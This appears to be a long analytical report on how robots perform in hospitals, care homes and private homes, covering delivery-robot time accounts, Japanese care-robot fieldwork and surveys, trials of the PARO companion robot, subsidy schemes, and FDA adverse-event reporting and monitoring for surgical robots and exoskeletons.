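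Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute the difference to the work on each ward. Staff on the medical wards had little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot could not detect whether it had arrived at a bad moment. Staff also felt that the robot created more work than it saved, and it often got stuck in their busy, cluttered corridors. The post-natal ward had fewer emergencies. Boinot, in *A robot as a co-worker?*, adds that a support worker there was always available to load the linen, so the robot rarely interrupted anyone else.

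Later studies of different robots and tasks mostly had similar findings. In a Danish hospital basement, the robots were meant to help the kitchen staff, while the porters got no benefit and had to drive round them. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. At ChristianaCare, the departments that sent items also gained more than the nurses who received them, but there was no similar hostility.

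But the Danish study also shows that a promised benefit isn't enough. Eight of the 16 kitchen workers Tornbjerg and Kanstrup interviewed did the robots' jobs themselves because they couldn't rely on the robots. The porters' sabotage was part of the reason, so one group's dislike of a robot can make it useless to another.

This evidence comes from interviews and observation at a few hospitals, and it can't show how much each cause matters. It does suggest that a successful trial on one ward is a poor predictor of success on another. A hospital would learn more by trying the robot on both its calmest and busiest wards, and by asking people who don't benefit from the robot as well as those who send it on errands.

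Hospitals have kept using TUG robots for ordinary hauling. The Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* shows one pulling a meal cart in 2023. Delivering meals suits a robot because they leave one kitchen at set times and the carts are heavy to push.

### A time account

A hospital can estimate whether a delivery robot saves time with a simple sum:

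minutes gained per day = N × (s − l − u − w) − R × r

N is the number of deliveries a day, and s is the staff time one delivery saves. The hospital subtracts from s the time staff spend loading and sending the robot (l), unlocking and unloading it (u), and waiting or searching for the item (w). R is the number of rescues a day, and r is the staff time each one takes.

As an illustration, suppose one robot makes 15 deliveries a day, roughly the rate for each robot at ChristianaCare. Each delivery saves a person an 8-minute errand but takes 2 minutes for loading, 1 for unlocking and 1 for searching. The net gain is 4 minutes per delivery, or an hour a day. A rescue takes 15 minutes, because somebody has to stop work, find the robot, free it and get back. Four rescues a day therefore cancel the gain, even if the other 11 deliveries need no rescue.

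The table compares these short errands with long ones that each save 25 minutes, close to the saving the Los Angeles hospital reports. It values staff time at $40 an hour and assumes errands run every day of the year.

| Rescues a day | Short errands: minutes gained a day | Value a year | Long errands: minutes gained a day | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | $14,600 | 315 | $76,650 |
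| 2 | 30 | $7,300 | 285 | $69,350 |
| 4 | 0 | $0 | 255 | $62,050 |
| 6 | −30 | −$7,300 | 225 | $54,750 |

Serve expects each hospital to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year, according to Proof News. If a hospital has three robots, that is about $100,000 per robot. On these assumptions, the robot doesn't pay for itself even on long errands with no rescues. It would need 20 long errands a day to break even. On short errands it would need more than 100 a day, but at 38 minutes each, it can finish only about 25 in a 16-hour day.

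Rescues matter much less on long errands, where most of the gain remains even with six a day. Errand length is therefore the first thing to measure. The hospital can then record rescues during a trial, including those by passers-by who don't report them.

Paying an associate to look after the robots shifts the work of rescuing them to someone else but doesn't remove it. One associate working seven hours a day for three robots spends 140 minutes per robot, more than twice the hour saved by having the robot run short errands. This may still be worthwhile if it keeps nurses at the bedside, because their time is scarcer.

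An overall time saving can also leave some staff worse off. If a pharmacy technician saves 8 minutes and a nurse spends 5 looking for the package, the hospital saves 3 minutes, but the nurse loses 5. Robots are particularly poorly suited to informal errands. ChristianaCare's nurses often borrowed supplies from the next ward, which took about 3 minutes. With a robot, the same errand could take 15 minutes, because one nurse had to phone another, who had to stop work, call the robot, wait for it and load it.

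The sum leaves out some effects. A robot can run errands at night, when few people are free, and ChristianaCare found this useful for moving medical records. But a nurse walking down a corridor may notice a patient gasping for breath, which a delivery robot won't.

### A more general robot on trial in Milan

Alter-Ego, developed by the Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Pisa, does a wider range of jobs than Moxi. It is about 1.2 metres tall, runs on two wheels and has two arms that can be made less stiff so that they give way more easily on contact. The Maugeri hospital in Milan has been testing it since April 2026 on a ward for people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerves that control the muscles.

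eNCA's *Meet Alter-Ego* reports that the robot can stand in for a doctor who is working remotely, bring a patient a bottle of water or guide someone to treatment. It also asks patients how much pain they are in and sends their answers to the nurses. None of these tasks involves giving medicines, lifting anyone or making a clinical decision.

Alter-Ego can work under remote control, semi-autonomously or autonomously, according to 9colonne. A hospital should ask which mode each task uses, because a robot that needs an operator for every bottle of water saves no staff time. The researchers should report the trial's results separately for each mode.

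Some of the tasks hardly need a robot. A bedside tablet could collect pain scores for far less money, as long as the patient could operate it. Fetching things might help more, since people with ALS lose the use of their hands, but bringing them drinks is risky because many have trouble swallowing. The robot, or whoever sends it, must check which patients can drink safely.

The trial also covers the period after patients go home. In the Italian Institute of Technology's *Maugeri, the IIT and the University of Pisa bring robotics to hospitals*, a neurologist at the hospital describes the robot as a way to extend the reach of the whole care team, including physiotherapists. This is what the developers hope for, and there seem to be no published results as of December 2026. A useful report on the trial would include how often staff stepped in, how much time the robot took up, and whether patients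 liked it.

### Theatre time, teams and room layout in surgery

A surgical robot mostly stays in one room, so it depends less on lifts, but it takes up operating-room time, which is some of the most expensive in the hospital. Before a da Vinci operation, staff cover the arms with sterile drapes, move the cart into place and attach the arms to the tubes that enter the patient's body.

Suppose an operating theatre is open for eight hours and fits in four operations of 100 minutes, each followed by 20 minutes of cleaning and preparation. If the robot adds 15 minutes of set-up to each operation, the day runs an hour late or the hospital has to drop a patient from the list. Set-up usually gets faster with practice, so a hospital that shares a few robotic operations among many teams may keep all the teams slow. Patients who recover sooner can free beds on the ward, but this doesn't make up for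 the lost theatre time.

The whole team needs training, not just the surgeon. With most systems, the surgeon at the console can't easily see what the bedside staff are doing, so people have to say aloud what they would otherwise show with a glance or a gesture. The team also has to practise removing the robot quickly, in case heavy bleeding forces the surgeon to switch to open surgery. If robotic operations can run late, night and weekend staff need this practice too.

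The operating theatre may need rearranging because the cart, console and video equipment take up floor space, and the anaesthetist must still be able to reach the patient's airway with the robot's arms in place. A hospital can check much of this before buying by taping the equipment's outlines on the theatre floor and rehearsing an operation, including an emergency. A system built into the operating table, such as Ottava, might leave more of the floor clear.

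The British government's 2025 industrial strategy promised £40 million for a network of robotics adoption hubs, planned for 2026, to help organisations in health care and other industries introduce robots. A hub could let a surgical team practise attaching a robot's arms to a manikin and removing them, without closing an operating theatre. It could also collect set-up times from several hospitals, so that a new buyer could plan realistic operating lists for the first few months. The team would still have to rehearse in its own theatre, where the doors, cables and anaesthetic equipment may be in different places.

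## Running a robot in care homes and private homes

Care homes have fewer staff than hospitals and usually no technician, so a care worker probably has to restart the robot while a resident waits. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Japanese rules require one care worker or nurse for every three residents, and only a part-time doctor in the most common type of nursing home. Many residents have dementia and may forget what a robot is for. Most stay for the rest of their lives, in rooms crowded with their belongings, and they and their carers get to know each other well. In a private home there may be only one carer, which leaves nobody to attend to the robot while that carer sleeps.

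Most of the evidence comes from Japan, because few other countries have used care robots widely. In 2009 the Japanese government began funding work on a safety standard for personal care robots, which became ISO 13482. In 2013 it added a programme to develop the robots, and in 2015 it introduced subsidies for nursing homes that bought them. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won’t Save Japan*, reports that the government had spent over $300 million by 2018, when the world market for such robots was worth $48 million. Some of the keenest early users were outside Japan. CaMP Anthropology's *Shawn Bender on his book, Feeling Machines* (2025) reports that Denmark was the first country to bring PARO, the robotic seal, into dementia care.

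### Three robots in one Japanese care home

In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright describes studying both the developers of care robots and their intended users. Wright spent three months with engineers at the institute that ran the government's main care robot project. As far as Wright knew, they visited a care home once in that time. Wright then spent seven months in a care home south of Tokyo. The home, which had about 60 residents and 25 staff, tried out three robots for six weeks.

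The first robot, Hug, lifts a person from a bed or chair and lowers them somewhere else. Care workers rejected it almost at once, although more than 80% of them had back pain and they still lifted residents by hand. Some residents found it uncomfortable, though others didn't mind. In *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told Danely that one care worker said it moved people "like a piece of luggage". Staff also couldn't leave Hug in a corridor or bedroom, where somebody might trip over it, so they had to fetch it for each lift and put it away again.

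Allison, who reviewed the book, puts the number of lifts at 400 a day. If fetching and storing the machine added two minutes to each lift, using it every time would take more than 13 extra staff hours a day.

PARO, the robot seal, was easier to use, and staff and residents liked it for the first few days. Then one man discovered the zip underneath and kept trying to take off its fur. A woman began taking it to her room and putting it to bed, often in tears, and eventually refused to eat or sleep without it. Staff decided to limit and supervise residents' time with PARO, and quite often put it out of reach instead, Wright says in Tech Won't Save Us' *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*.

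The third robot was Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall that led exercise sessions. It needed Wi-Fi, but the home had barely any. Residents at the back couldn't see it or make out its high voice, and most people didn't follow its instructions. A care worker therefore stood beside Pepper, copying its movements and repeating its words. Before Pepper arrived, the same worker would have led the session and talked to the residents.

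The manager concluded that none of the three saved enough work and didn't adopt them. The staff weren't against technology in general. They already kept their records on iPads, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which did a job nobody wanted to do.

This was one home, and six weeks may be too short for staff to get used to a machine. But the result doesn't seem unusual, since Marshall reports that fewer than half of care staff in Japanese facilities with robots found them useful. A stronger criticism is that the staff's opinion counted for more than the residents' experience. Hundt (2024), in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, accepts much of Wright's argument but thinks the book's descriptions of residents suggest that PARO may have done better than the staff or Wright believed. A robot that makes work for staff can still be good for a resident, and a trial that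 measures only labour savings won't show this.

### What surveys of nursing homes found

Economists have reached much more favourable conclusions from surveys of hundreds of homes. Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 national survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. The most common kind, in 15% of homes, was a monitoring system that alerts staff when a resident gets out of bed, falls or needs help. About 8% had robots for lifting and moving people, including ones that care workers wear, and 3% had communication robots.

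A simple comparison of homes with and without robots could mislead, because well-run homes may be more likely to buy robots and also find it easier to recruit. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used the fact that some of Japan's prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots than others. If the subsidies affect staffing only by leading homes to buy robots, then:

effect of robots = difference in staffing between prefectures ÷ difference in the share of homes with robots

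Suppose that generous subsidies raise the share of homes with robots by 20 percentage points, and that staffing in the prefectures offering them is 5% higher. The method then gives an estimate that robots increased staff by 25% at each home that bought them because of the subsidy. It also magnifies errors, so if something else about those prefectures had raised staffing by 1%, the estimate would be 5 points too high.

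| Outcome | Simple comparison | Estimate based on subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 4% more (not significant) | 28% more |
| Nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | 8% more (not significant) | About twice as many |
| Homes that find it hard to keep staff | 2 points fewer (not significant) | 26 points fewer |

All of the increase was in workers on flexible contracts, who often work part-time and get fewer benefits. The survey counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers would appear to have added staff. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the total amount of care may not have changed.

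The estimates in the last column also look too large. The percentages are those reported in the paper, but its model uses logarithms, and an exact conversion of the figure for flexible care workers gives nearly three times as many workers rather than twice as many. The average home had about 12 such workers, and it is hard to believe that buying a robot with a subsidy of at most $1,000 would lead it to take on 20 more. The researchers checked that prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets, which supports the results, but the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

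In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed homes over time, surveying them in 2020 and 2022 about staffing and care quality. As homes adopted more robots, fewer staff left, and the homes used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more care workers or nurses, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute. The use of robots that help residents move about was associated with more falls.

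ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024) reports a correlation, but it also says that the quality of care "improved immensely" in homes with robots, which readers could easily take to mean that the robots caused the improvement. A home that buys bed monitors may be reorganising its night shifts at the same time, which could also improve care.

A newer study, *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* (2026), is better able to separate cause from coincidence because it uses a lottery for robot subsidies. One Japanese prefecture held the lottery in 2021 because it had more applicants than it could fund. The study compares 72 facilities that won with 128 that lost. Winners reduced their care workers by about one person relative to losers in the first year (confidence interval 0.01 to 2.20), and the difference shrank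 over the next two years. The share of part-time staff also fell slightly more among the winners. Eggleston and colleagues found changes in the opposite direction on both measures.

Because a lottery awarded the subsidies, the results can't be explained by better-run homes choosing robots. However, the study covers only one prefecture during the pandemic, and the first-year result is only just statistically significant. The researchers knew which facilities had won a subsidy but not which robots each facility bought or whether anyone used them. The three studies give little reason to expect either mass job losses or a large increase in staff.

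### How the fieldwork and the surveys can both be right

Wright's findings differ from the surveys' partly because they mostly concern different machines. Wright observed a robotic pet, a humanoid and a lifting robot that staff had to wheel around. In the 2017 survey, only about 3% of homes had lifting machines of that kind, and about 3% had communication robots. The surveys' best results are for monitors, which can save a care worker a walk to a resident's room. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitors said they made fewer visits to rooms, and 42% said the monitors reduced psychological strain.

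The Japanese government counts stationary monitors as robots, though they are barely robots in the ordinary sense. A monitor has no arm that could hurt someone, nobody has to fetch it, and residents can't take it to bed with them. The good results for monitors are therefore very weak evidence of how embodied AI robots that lift, wash or feed people would perform.

The homes also differ. Homes with robots in the 2017 survey were larger and more likely to have a human resources manager, wheelchair lifts and wheelchair scales. Staff in Wright's home lifted people by hand, without even simple slings. A home that already uses a hoist has solved some of the problems that caused Hug to fail, such as where to keep the machine and how to persuade staff that using one isn't disrespectful.

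It also matters whether a survey asks managers or care workers. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in 2020, over 85% agreed that lifting robots reduce workers' physical burden. Managers approve the purchase but don't operate the robots. *Resistance to ICT and Robotic Technologies Among Care Workers* (Oh, 2026) reports that of 548 care workers surveyed in western Japan, about 18% had some resistance to such technology and more than half doubted they could operate it well. Workers with more resistance were also more likely to want to leave. That doesn't prove the technology causes this, because someone already unhappy at work may dislike a new machine too.

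Wright predicted that robots would pay off only in larger homes with less skilled and worse-paid staff, possibly migrants who speak little Japanese, because the robots turn conversation and touch into machine operation. Eggleston and colleagues also linked robots to larger homes, and found that the extra jobs were all on flexible contracts. They present these contracts as a way to keep people in care work, while Wright would probably see them as the start of a decline. The survey doesn't settle this disagreement. Wages were about the same in homes with and without robots, and the apparent link with hiring foreign workers disappeared once the researchers used the subsidies to estimate it.

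### Trials of companion robots for people with dementia

Among care robots for older people, only companion robots have been tested in a substantial number of randomised trials, most of which used PARO. It responds to touch and sound, can learn its name, and moves its head, flippers and tail. The table shows results pooled from several trials, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people with the robot did better.

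| Review | Outcome | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (2019) | Agitation | 0.32 (0.04 to 0.61) |
| | Depression | −0.09 (−0.39 to 0.21) |
| *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026) | Agitation | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) |
| Ong and colleagues, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* (2025) | Social interaction | 0.49 (0.01 to 0.97) |
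| | Positive mood | 0.43 (0.21 to 0.64) |
| | Quality of life | 0.09 (−0.28 to 0.46) |

An effect of 0.32 would mean that the average person with a robot was calmer than about 63% of people without one. That would be useful, since the alternative is often medication, but the effect may not be real. The two agitation results share two trials, so they are not independent. The newer review added other trials and used a more cautious method, and its interval includes zero.

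The two largest trials in the newer review had conflicting results. Moyle and colleagues compared PARO with usual care in 271 people and found no significant difference in agitation. Petersen and colleagues found a clear benefit among 61 people, using a different scale. Moyle's trial deserves more weight because it was larger. The best-supported claim is that people with dementia are often in a better mood and more sociable around the robot. *Effectiveness of Robot Care Intervention and Maintenance for People with Dementia* (2024), which pooled 20 studies of 1,672 people, also found benefits for social health.

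Reviewers disagree about which residents should be offered PARO. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* (2023) describes a trial in which people with milder impairment and less agitation benefited more. The trial's researchers advised against using PARO with highly agitated people. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* (2025) cites a review that found PARO more useful in advanced dementia. A few people may get worse. *Psychosocial Health Interventions by Social Robots* (2019) notes a trial in which irritability increased. A home can deal with this uncertainty fairly easily by offering the robot for a week or two, watching how the resident responds and stopping if they become upset.

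Most of these trials don't show whether the robot saves staff any work. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* (2026) comes closer to showing this. It randomly assigned six group homes, with 85 participants, to PARO sessions once or three times a week for a month. Residents used the robot largely by themselves. Caregivers' burden scores fell by 3.29 points more with three weekly sessions than with one (confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). Residents' symptoms also improved by 1.98 points more, but this difference was not statistically significant.

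The result is encouraging and very different from Wright's experience, but with only six homes, one unusually calm home could change it. The study had no group without a robot, and caregivers, who knew how often the seal came, normally provide the answers for both scores. The researchers attribute the unclear result on symptoms to the small sample. That may be true, but the result could also be unclear because the robot did nothing for symptoms.

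### Deception and human contact

Some people object to companion robots even when they work well. A person with dementia may believe that a robot seal is alive, and staff who play along are encouraging a false belief in someone who can't easily correct it. Giving adults a robot pet may also be treating them like children. *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* found that studies of such technology hardly ever discuss these questions.

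Defenders can reply that nobody has to lie, because staff can call PARO a robot every time they bring it out. A resident can enjoy stroking it without being fooled, just as someone can cry at a film knowing it is fiction. This is a good answer for people with mild dementia, but a weaker one for people who no longer remember or understand the explanation, and they may be the ones who become most attached.

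The woman who put PARO to bed is a hard case for both sides. The robot clearly meant a lot to her, and taking it away on principle would have been cruel, but she stopped eating without it. What would happen when the battery failed or the six-week trial ended seems more important than whether she thought it was alive. A home that borrows a companion robot should decide beforehand what it will do if a resident can't part with it.

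The other worry is that a care home will give residents a robot in place of company. Marshall quotes the sociologist Sherry Turkle's view that robots may one day care for us but will never care about us. The evidence on how robots affect human contact is mixed. The pooled trials found more social interaction, and passing PARO round a table gives people something to talk about. At the care home Wright studied, though, care workers spent time managing the robots instead of talking to residents.

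The outcome probably depends on what staff do with any time the robot frees. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston argue that care workers shift their effort to tasks that need a human touch, but a home under pressure to cut costs might cut staff hours instead. This matters most when sessions are self-directed, as in the group homes. That trial's two main scores measured symptoms and caregiver burden, not whether residents spent more time alone. Future trials could record how many minutes a day each resident spends with another person.

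### Robots in private homes

Most older people in Japan who need care get it from relatives, often for years and around the clock. Danely spent about a decade studying these carers, and robots never came up. The most advanced technology Danely saw was an emergency call button. The carers talked about touch and being physically close to the person, much as the staff did at the care home Wright studied.

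*Survey shows broad openness among users*, which covers a survey led by Chiba University, reports that many people would accept home-care robots if they could trust them to be safe and private. Eggleston and colleagues cite a Hungarian survey in which family carers wanted help with movement, daily tasks and emergency calls, but were more hesitant about feeding and personal care. Surveys like these measure how people imagine they would feel about a robot, which may change once they use one. The staff at Wright's home also liked PARO at first.

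Eggleston and colleagues note that feeding robots have helped some patients eat more independently and reduced carers' hands-on work. The robot takes over the slowest part, lifting each bite to the mouth, but somebody still has to cook, cut up the food, position the robot and wash it afterwards. If a carer saves 25 minutes of feeding but spends 15 on setting up and cleaning, the gain is 10 minutes a meal. For the person eating, the bigger benefit may be choosing the next bite and not keeping anyone waiting.

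Unlike most residents with dementia, many disabled users can supervise the robot themselves. Someone who can't move their arms may still be able to steer a robot with a head movement or a voice command, stop it when it goes wrong and try again. With this shared control, the user can recover from a missed bite without calling for help. It works only if the controls are good and the person isn't too tired to use them. The robot also has to fail safely when nobody else is in the house.

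A demonstration on one afternoon can't show any of this, because the engineers are in the room and will have moved the table. A test has to last at least several days, with the engineers out of the house. The most useful results would be:

- how many meals or errands the user completed without anyone else touching the robot
- how long a carer spent each day on setting up, cleaning and charging
- what the user changed, such as the position of the plate, the speed or the order of steps
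- whether the user still chose the robot after the novelty had worn off

Larger programmes have so far focused on companionship rather than physical help. By 2022, about 115 South Korean local governments and 250 institutions had received more than 5,400 Hyodol companion robots. Research has a similar focus, and only 5 of the 83 studies that Shu and colleagues reviewed used a mechanical robot that was neither humanoid nor animal-shaped. The Alter-Ego trial in Milan, which is meant to continue after patients go home, is one of the more ambitious exceptions.

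### Who pays, and why some robots end up in a cupboard

Japanese nursing homes can't raise their prices to pay for a robot because the government sets the prices for publicly insured care. A robot also can't bring in many more residents, since these homes are already about 90% to 97% full. Eggleston and colleagues found that robots had no significant effect on revenue growth. A home has to recover the cost by saving labour or keeping staff longer, and many can't afford the initial outlay. In a 2019 survey of more than 8,000 Japanese care providers, many said they lacked the budget for robots (Kato, 2025, *Determinants of Employing Foreign Workers and Introducing Robots*).

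The subsidies were meant to solve this. In 2017 they typically covered half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000), on a first-come, first-served basis. The cap favoured cheap devices. A home that bought a 200,000-yen monitor got half its money back, but one that bought a million-yen lifting robot got only a tenth. This may be one reason monitors are so common.

The subsidies also cover buying a robot but not the hours that staff spend learning to use it, cleaning it and storing it, which caused problems in the home Wright studied. Prefectures set a target for the number of robots they will subsidise, and an unused robot counts towards that target as much as one used every day. A manager who can buy a robot at half price also has less reason to ask the night shift whether they want it.

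Adoption figures have the same flaw. In 2017, 26% of nursing homes had robots. The figure that Allison quotes from the book for 2019 is lower, at about 10%, but it covers more than 9,000 care facilities, probably including day centres and home-care agencies, which have less use for bed monitors. Neither figure measures how many robots were switched on, and Wright suspects that use was lower.

Lease renewals are more revealing because customers must decide whether to keep paying. In 2018, 85% of Japanese businesses with a Pepper robot did not renew their lease, according to an interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. This was bad for Pepper's maker, but the customers were much better off leasing the robot than owning it.

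Under a revised scheme due to start in July 2026, Taiwan will reimburse the rental of smart assistive devices. *Adoption and Needs of Smart Care Technologies in Long-Term Care Facilities*, a national survey, predicts that this will increase their use among home-care providers. Cost was still a main barrier in Taiwan, especially for small facilities.

Renting would not have made Hug any easier to store, but the home could have sent it back. A public payer could go further by funding a trial of two or three months, with training included, and continuing only if the staff or the user asks to keep the robot. It could also ask for the robot's log of its running hours. Those hours can be misleading too, since Pepper's would include the time a care worker stood beside it repeating its words, so the payer would still need to ask whether a worker had to be there.

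## Monitoring a robot after installation

A robot that passed its trials can still perform worse once people rely on it. Its motors and instruments wear out, and its surroundings change. A rehabilitation clinic may start to accept people with more severe strokes than those in the maker's trial. A ward may move its storeroom, making a delivery robot's map outdated. The maker may send a software update, perhaps under a plan it agreed with the regulator beforehand, or may get a new owner, as Moxi's did. Changes in staff habits are harder to notice. Nurses who watched the robot closely in its first month may stop watching, or get so used to freeing it from a doorway that nobody records it.

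### Reporting injuries and malfunctions

The FDA receives over two million reports a year of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that may involve a medical device, according to its *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*. Manufacturers and the facilities that use their devices have different reporting duties. The deadlines in the table come from MedDeviceGuide, an online guide to the rules.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction | Deadline |
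|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA, if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone | 30 days, or 5 if urgent |
| Hospital or nursing home | To the FDA and the maker | To the maker | No duty | 10 working days |
| Patient or relative | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

A hospital doesn't have to report a robot arm that drifted but hurt nobody, although such near misses are often the earliest warning. In a private home, only the maker has to report problems, and it may never hear of them. The reporting rules also cover only medical devices, which excludes most delivery robots.

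The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. In March 2026, the FDA launched a new system for all its products that was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. A better search page won't solve the main problem, which is that the number of reports depends on three things at once:

reports = number of uses × true rate of events × share of events that people report

FDA's database shows how many reports a robot has received, but not how often the robot was used or what share of problems were reported. If reports about a robot double, the robot may have become twice as dangerous, hospitals may be using it twice as much, or a lawsuit may have prompted people to report more. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* therefore warns against using the reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices. A report also doesn't prove that the device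 caused the harm.

Many adverse event reports for medical devices are also late or incomplete. More than a million reports from September 2019 to December 2022 arrived late or had missing or invalid dates, according to a study described in *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing* (Kenner, 2026) covers newer research that found an undercount of at least 12,000 events.

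### Fourteen years of reports on surgical robots

In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) analysed the reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013. They searched MAUDE by device and manufacturer name, used software to extract details from the written descriptions, and checked the results by hand. They found 10,624 reports, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Makers and distributors filed about 98% of them.

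In 1,557 reports, broken or burnt pieces of an instrument fell into the patient, and the team usually had to stop and search for them. Another 1,111 involved sparks, burns or damaged covers at the instrument's tip. Instruments moved or switched on or off unintentionally in 1,078 reports, which included 52 injuries and two deaths. System errors and video problems were less common but accounted for 59% of the cases in which surgeons stopped using the robot and finished the operation another way.

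Alemzadeh and colleagues also used the maker's figures for the number of operations to estimate rates. From 2007 onwards, they found about 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, with little change from year to year. Reports of all kinds rose from an average of about 550 per 100,000 operations in 2004–2011 to about 1,000 in 2013, which could mean more faults or more complete reporting.

These estimates depend on the assumption that few injuries and deaths go unreported, which is harder to accept given the newer findings on late and missing reports. The researchers treat the reports as a lower bound. They also found nine times as many deaths per operation in heart, chest, and head and neck surgery as in other specialties, but those operations are more dangerous with or without a robot.

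The robots in the study were surgeon-controlled machines from before 2014, so the results can't show how often a robot running a learned policy would injure someone. The results are still widely used, and *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a July 2026 review, calls them the most comprehensive data available.

Newer analyses are narrower. Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty*, found 521 reports on robot-assisted hip replacement from 2017 to 2021, and hardware failures made up 56% of the events. *Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* used 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023, of which 46% involved harm to a patient. That percentage is not comparable with the 14% in the older study. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports in 2013 alone, so the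 newer set must be a selection.

A hospital that counts its own operations can calculate its actual malfunction rate. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* describes 295 operations with the Senhance robot at two hospitals, 3.4% of which had malfunctions. That rate is about six times the 2004–2011 average for all reported events in the FDA data. The robots and definitions differ, but part of the gap is probably due to malfunctions that nobody reports to the FDA.

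### Exoskeleton falls and fractures

The most worrying injuries from walking exoskeletons are broken bones, which can occur without a fall. People with spinal cord injuries often have weak leg bones from years of not standing, and may not feel a fracture. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, two people had device-related fractures when they first stood and stepped. Both may already have had undiagnosed heel fractures, so the researchers added foot X-rays to the screening. No further device-related fractures occurred.

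Screening doesn't always prevent fractures during exoskeleton training. *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* reports that one participant broke both heel bones after two practice sessions and one training session, although an experienced physiotherapist had screened them. It cites a review that put the incidence of fractures at 3.4%.

*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* describes a study in which programming errors caused three falls and faulty crutches caused more than ten others. An overhead tether caught the participants each time, but people who use an exoskeleton at home don't have one.

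It is hard to say how common these injuries are, because many studies don't mention harm. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* found information on adverse effects in only 36 of 87 studies. A clinic should therefore keep its own record of skin damage, swelling and fractures as well as falls, and check users' feet after the first few sessions.

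### A surgical device before and after AI

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), a Reuters investigation, examined the TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. It isn't a robot, but its maker added machine learning to it in 2021, after it had been on sale for about three years. The FDA had received eight reports about the device before the change, and received at least 100 between then and late 2025. At least ten people were injured in that later period, including two patients who allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

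The number of reports per year rose to roughly nine times its earlier level. Greater use, more complete reporting or less accurate software could each explain part of the rise, but the reports don't show how much each contributed. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the AI was at fault. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence that the device or its AI caused the injuries.

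Reuters cites a study that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. Of these, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. Hospitals should probably watch a new device most closely in its first year. They may also have to rely less on the FDA, since about 15 of the 40 scientists in its main unit for testing medical AI left in early 2025, according to current and former staff. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product.

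### How long it takes to notice a change

A hospital can monitor a robot by counting how often people intervene. An intervention could be any occasion when someone frees, steers or restarts the robot, or finishes its task.

Suppose a delivery robot normally needs 5 interventions per 100 tasks. The hospital counts interventions in blocks of 200 tasks, so it expects about 10 in each block, and it investigates if there are 16 or more. If the tasks are independent and each needs at most one intervention, the chance of reaching the limit is:

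P(alarm) = Σ C(200, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 16 to 200

Here, p is the true intervention rate, and C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 200. If p is 5%, the chance of a false alarm is 4.4%. If the rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm is 86%. The hospital would therefore usually detect a doubling within about 200 tasks, or 13 days for a robot that makes 15 deliveries a day. It would have a false alarm about once every ten months. Lowering the limit to 14 would detect 94% of doublings but raise the risk of a false alarm to 13% per block.

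Rarer events take much longer to monitor, because each block must still be large enough for the hospital to expect about 10 of them. The rates below are illustrative.

| Event | Usual rate | Tasks needed to notice a doubling | Time at 15 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has to help the robot | 5 in 100 | 200 | 13 days |
| The robot delivers to the wrong place | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | About 2 months |
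| The robot bumps into someone | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | Nearly 2 years |

At the rate of surgical injuries and deaths that Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated, a block would need about 12,000 operations. A hospital that does 500 robotic operations a year would take 24 years to reach that number, but surgeons worldwide did that many da Vinci operations in less than two days in 2025. If hospitals promptly reported every injury along with the number of operations, the maker or a national register could detect a doubling of the rate quickly. A single hospital has to monitor more common problems, such as malfunctions and switches to ordinary surgery.

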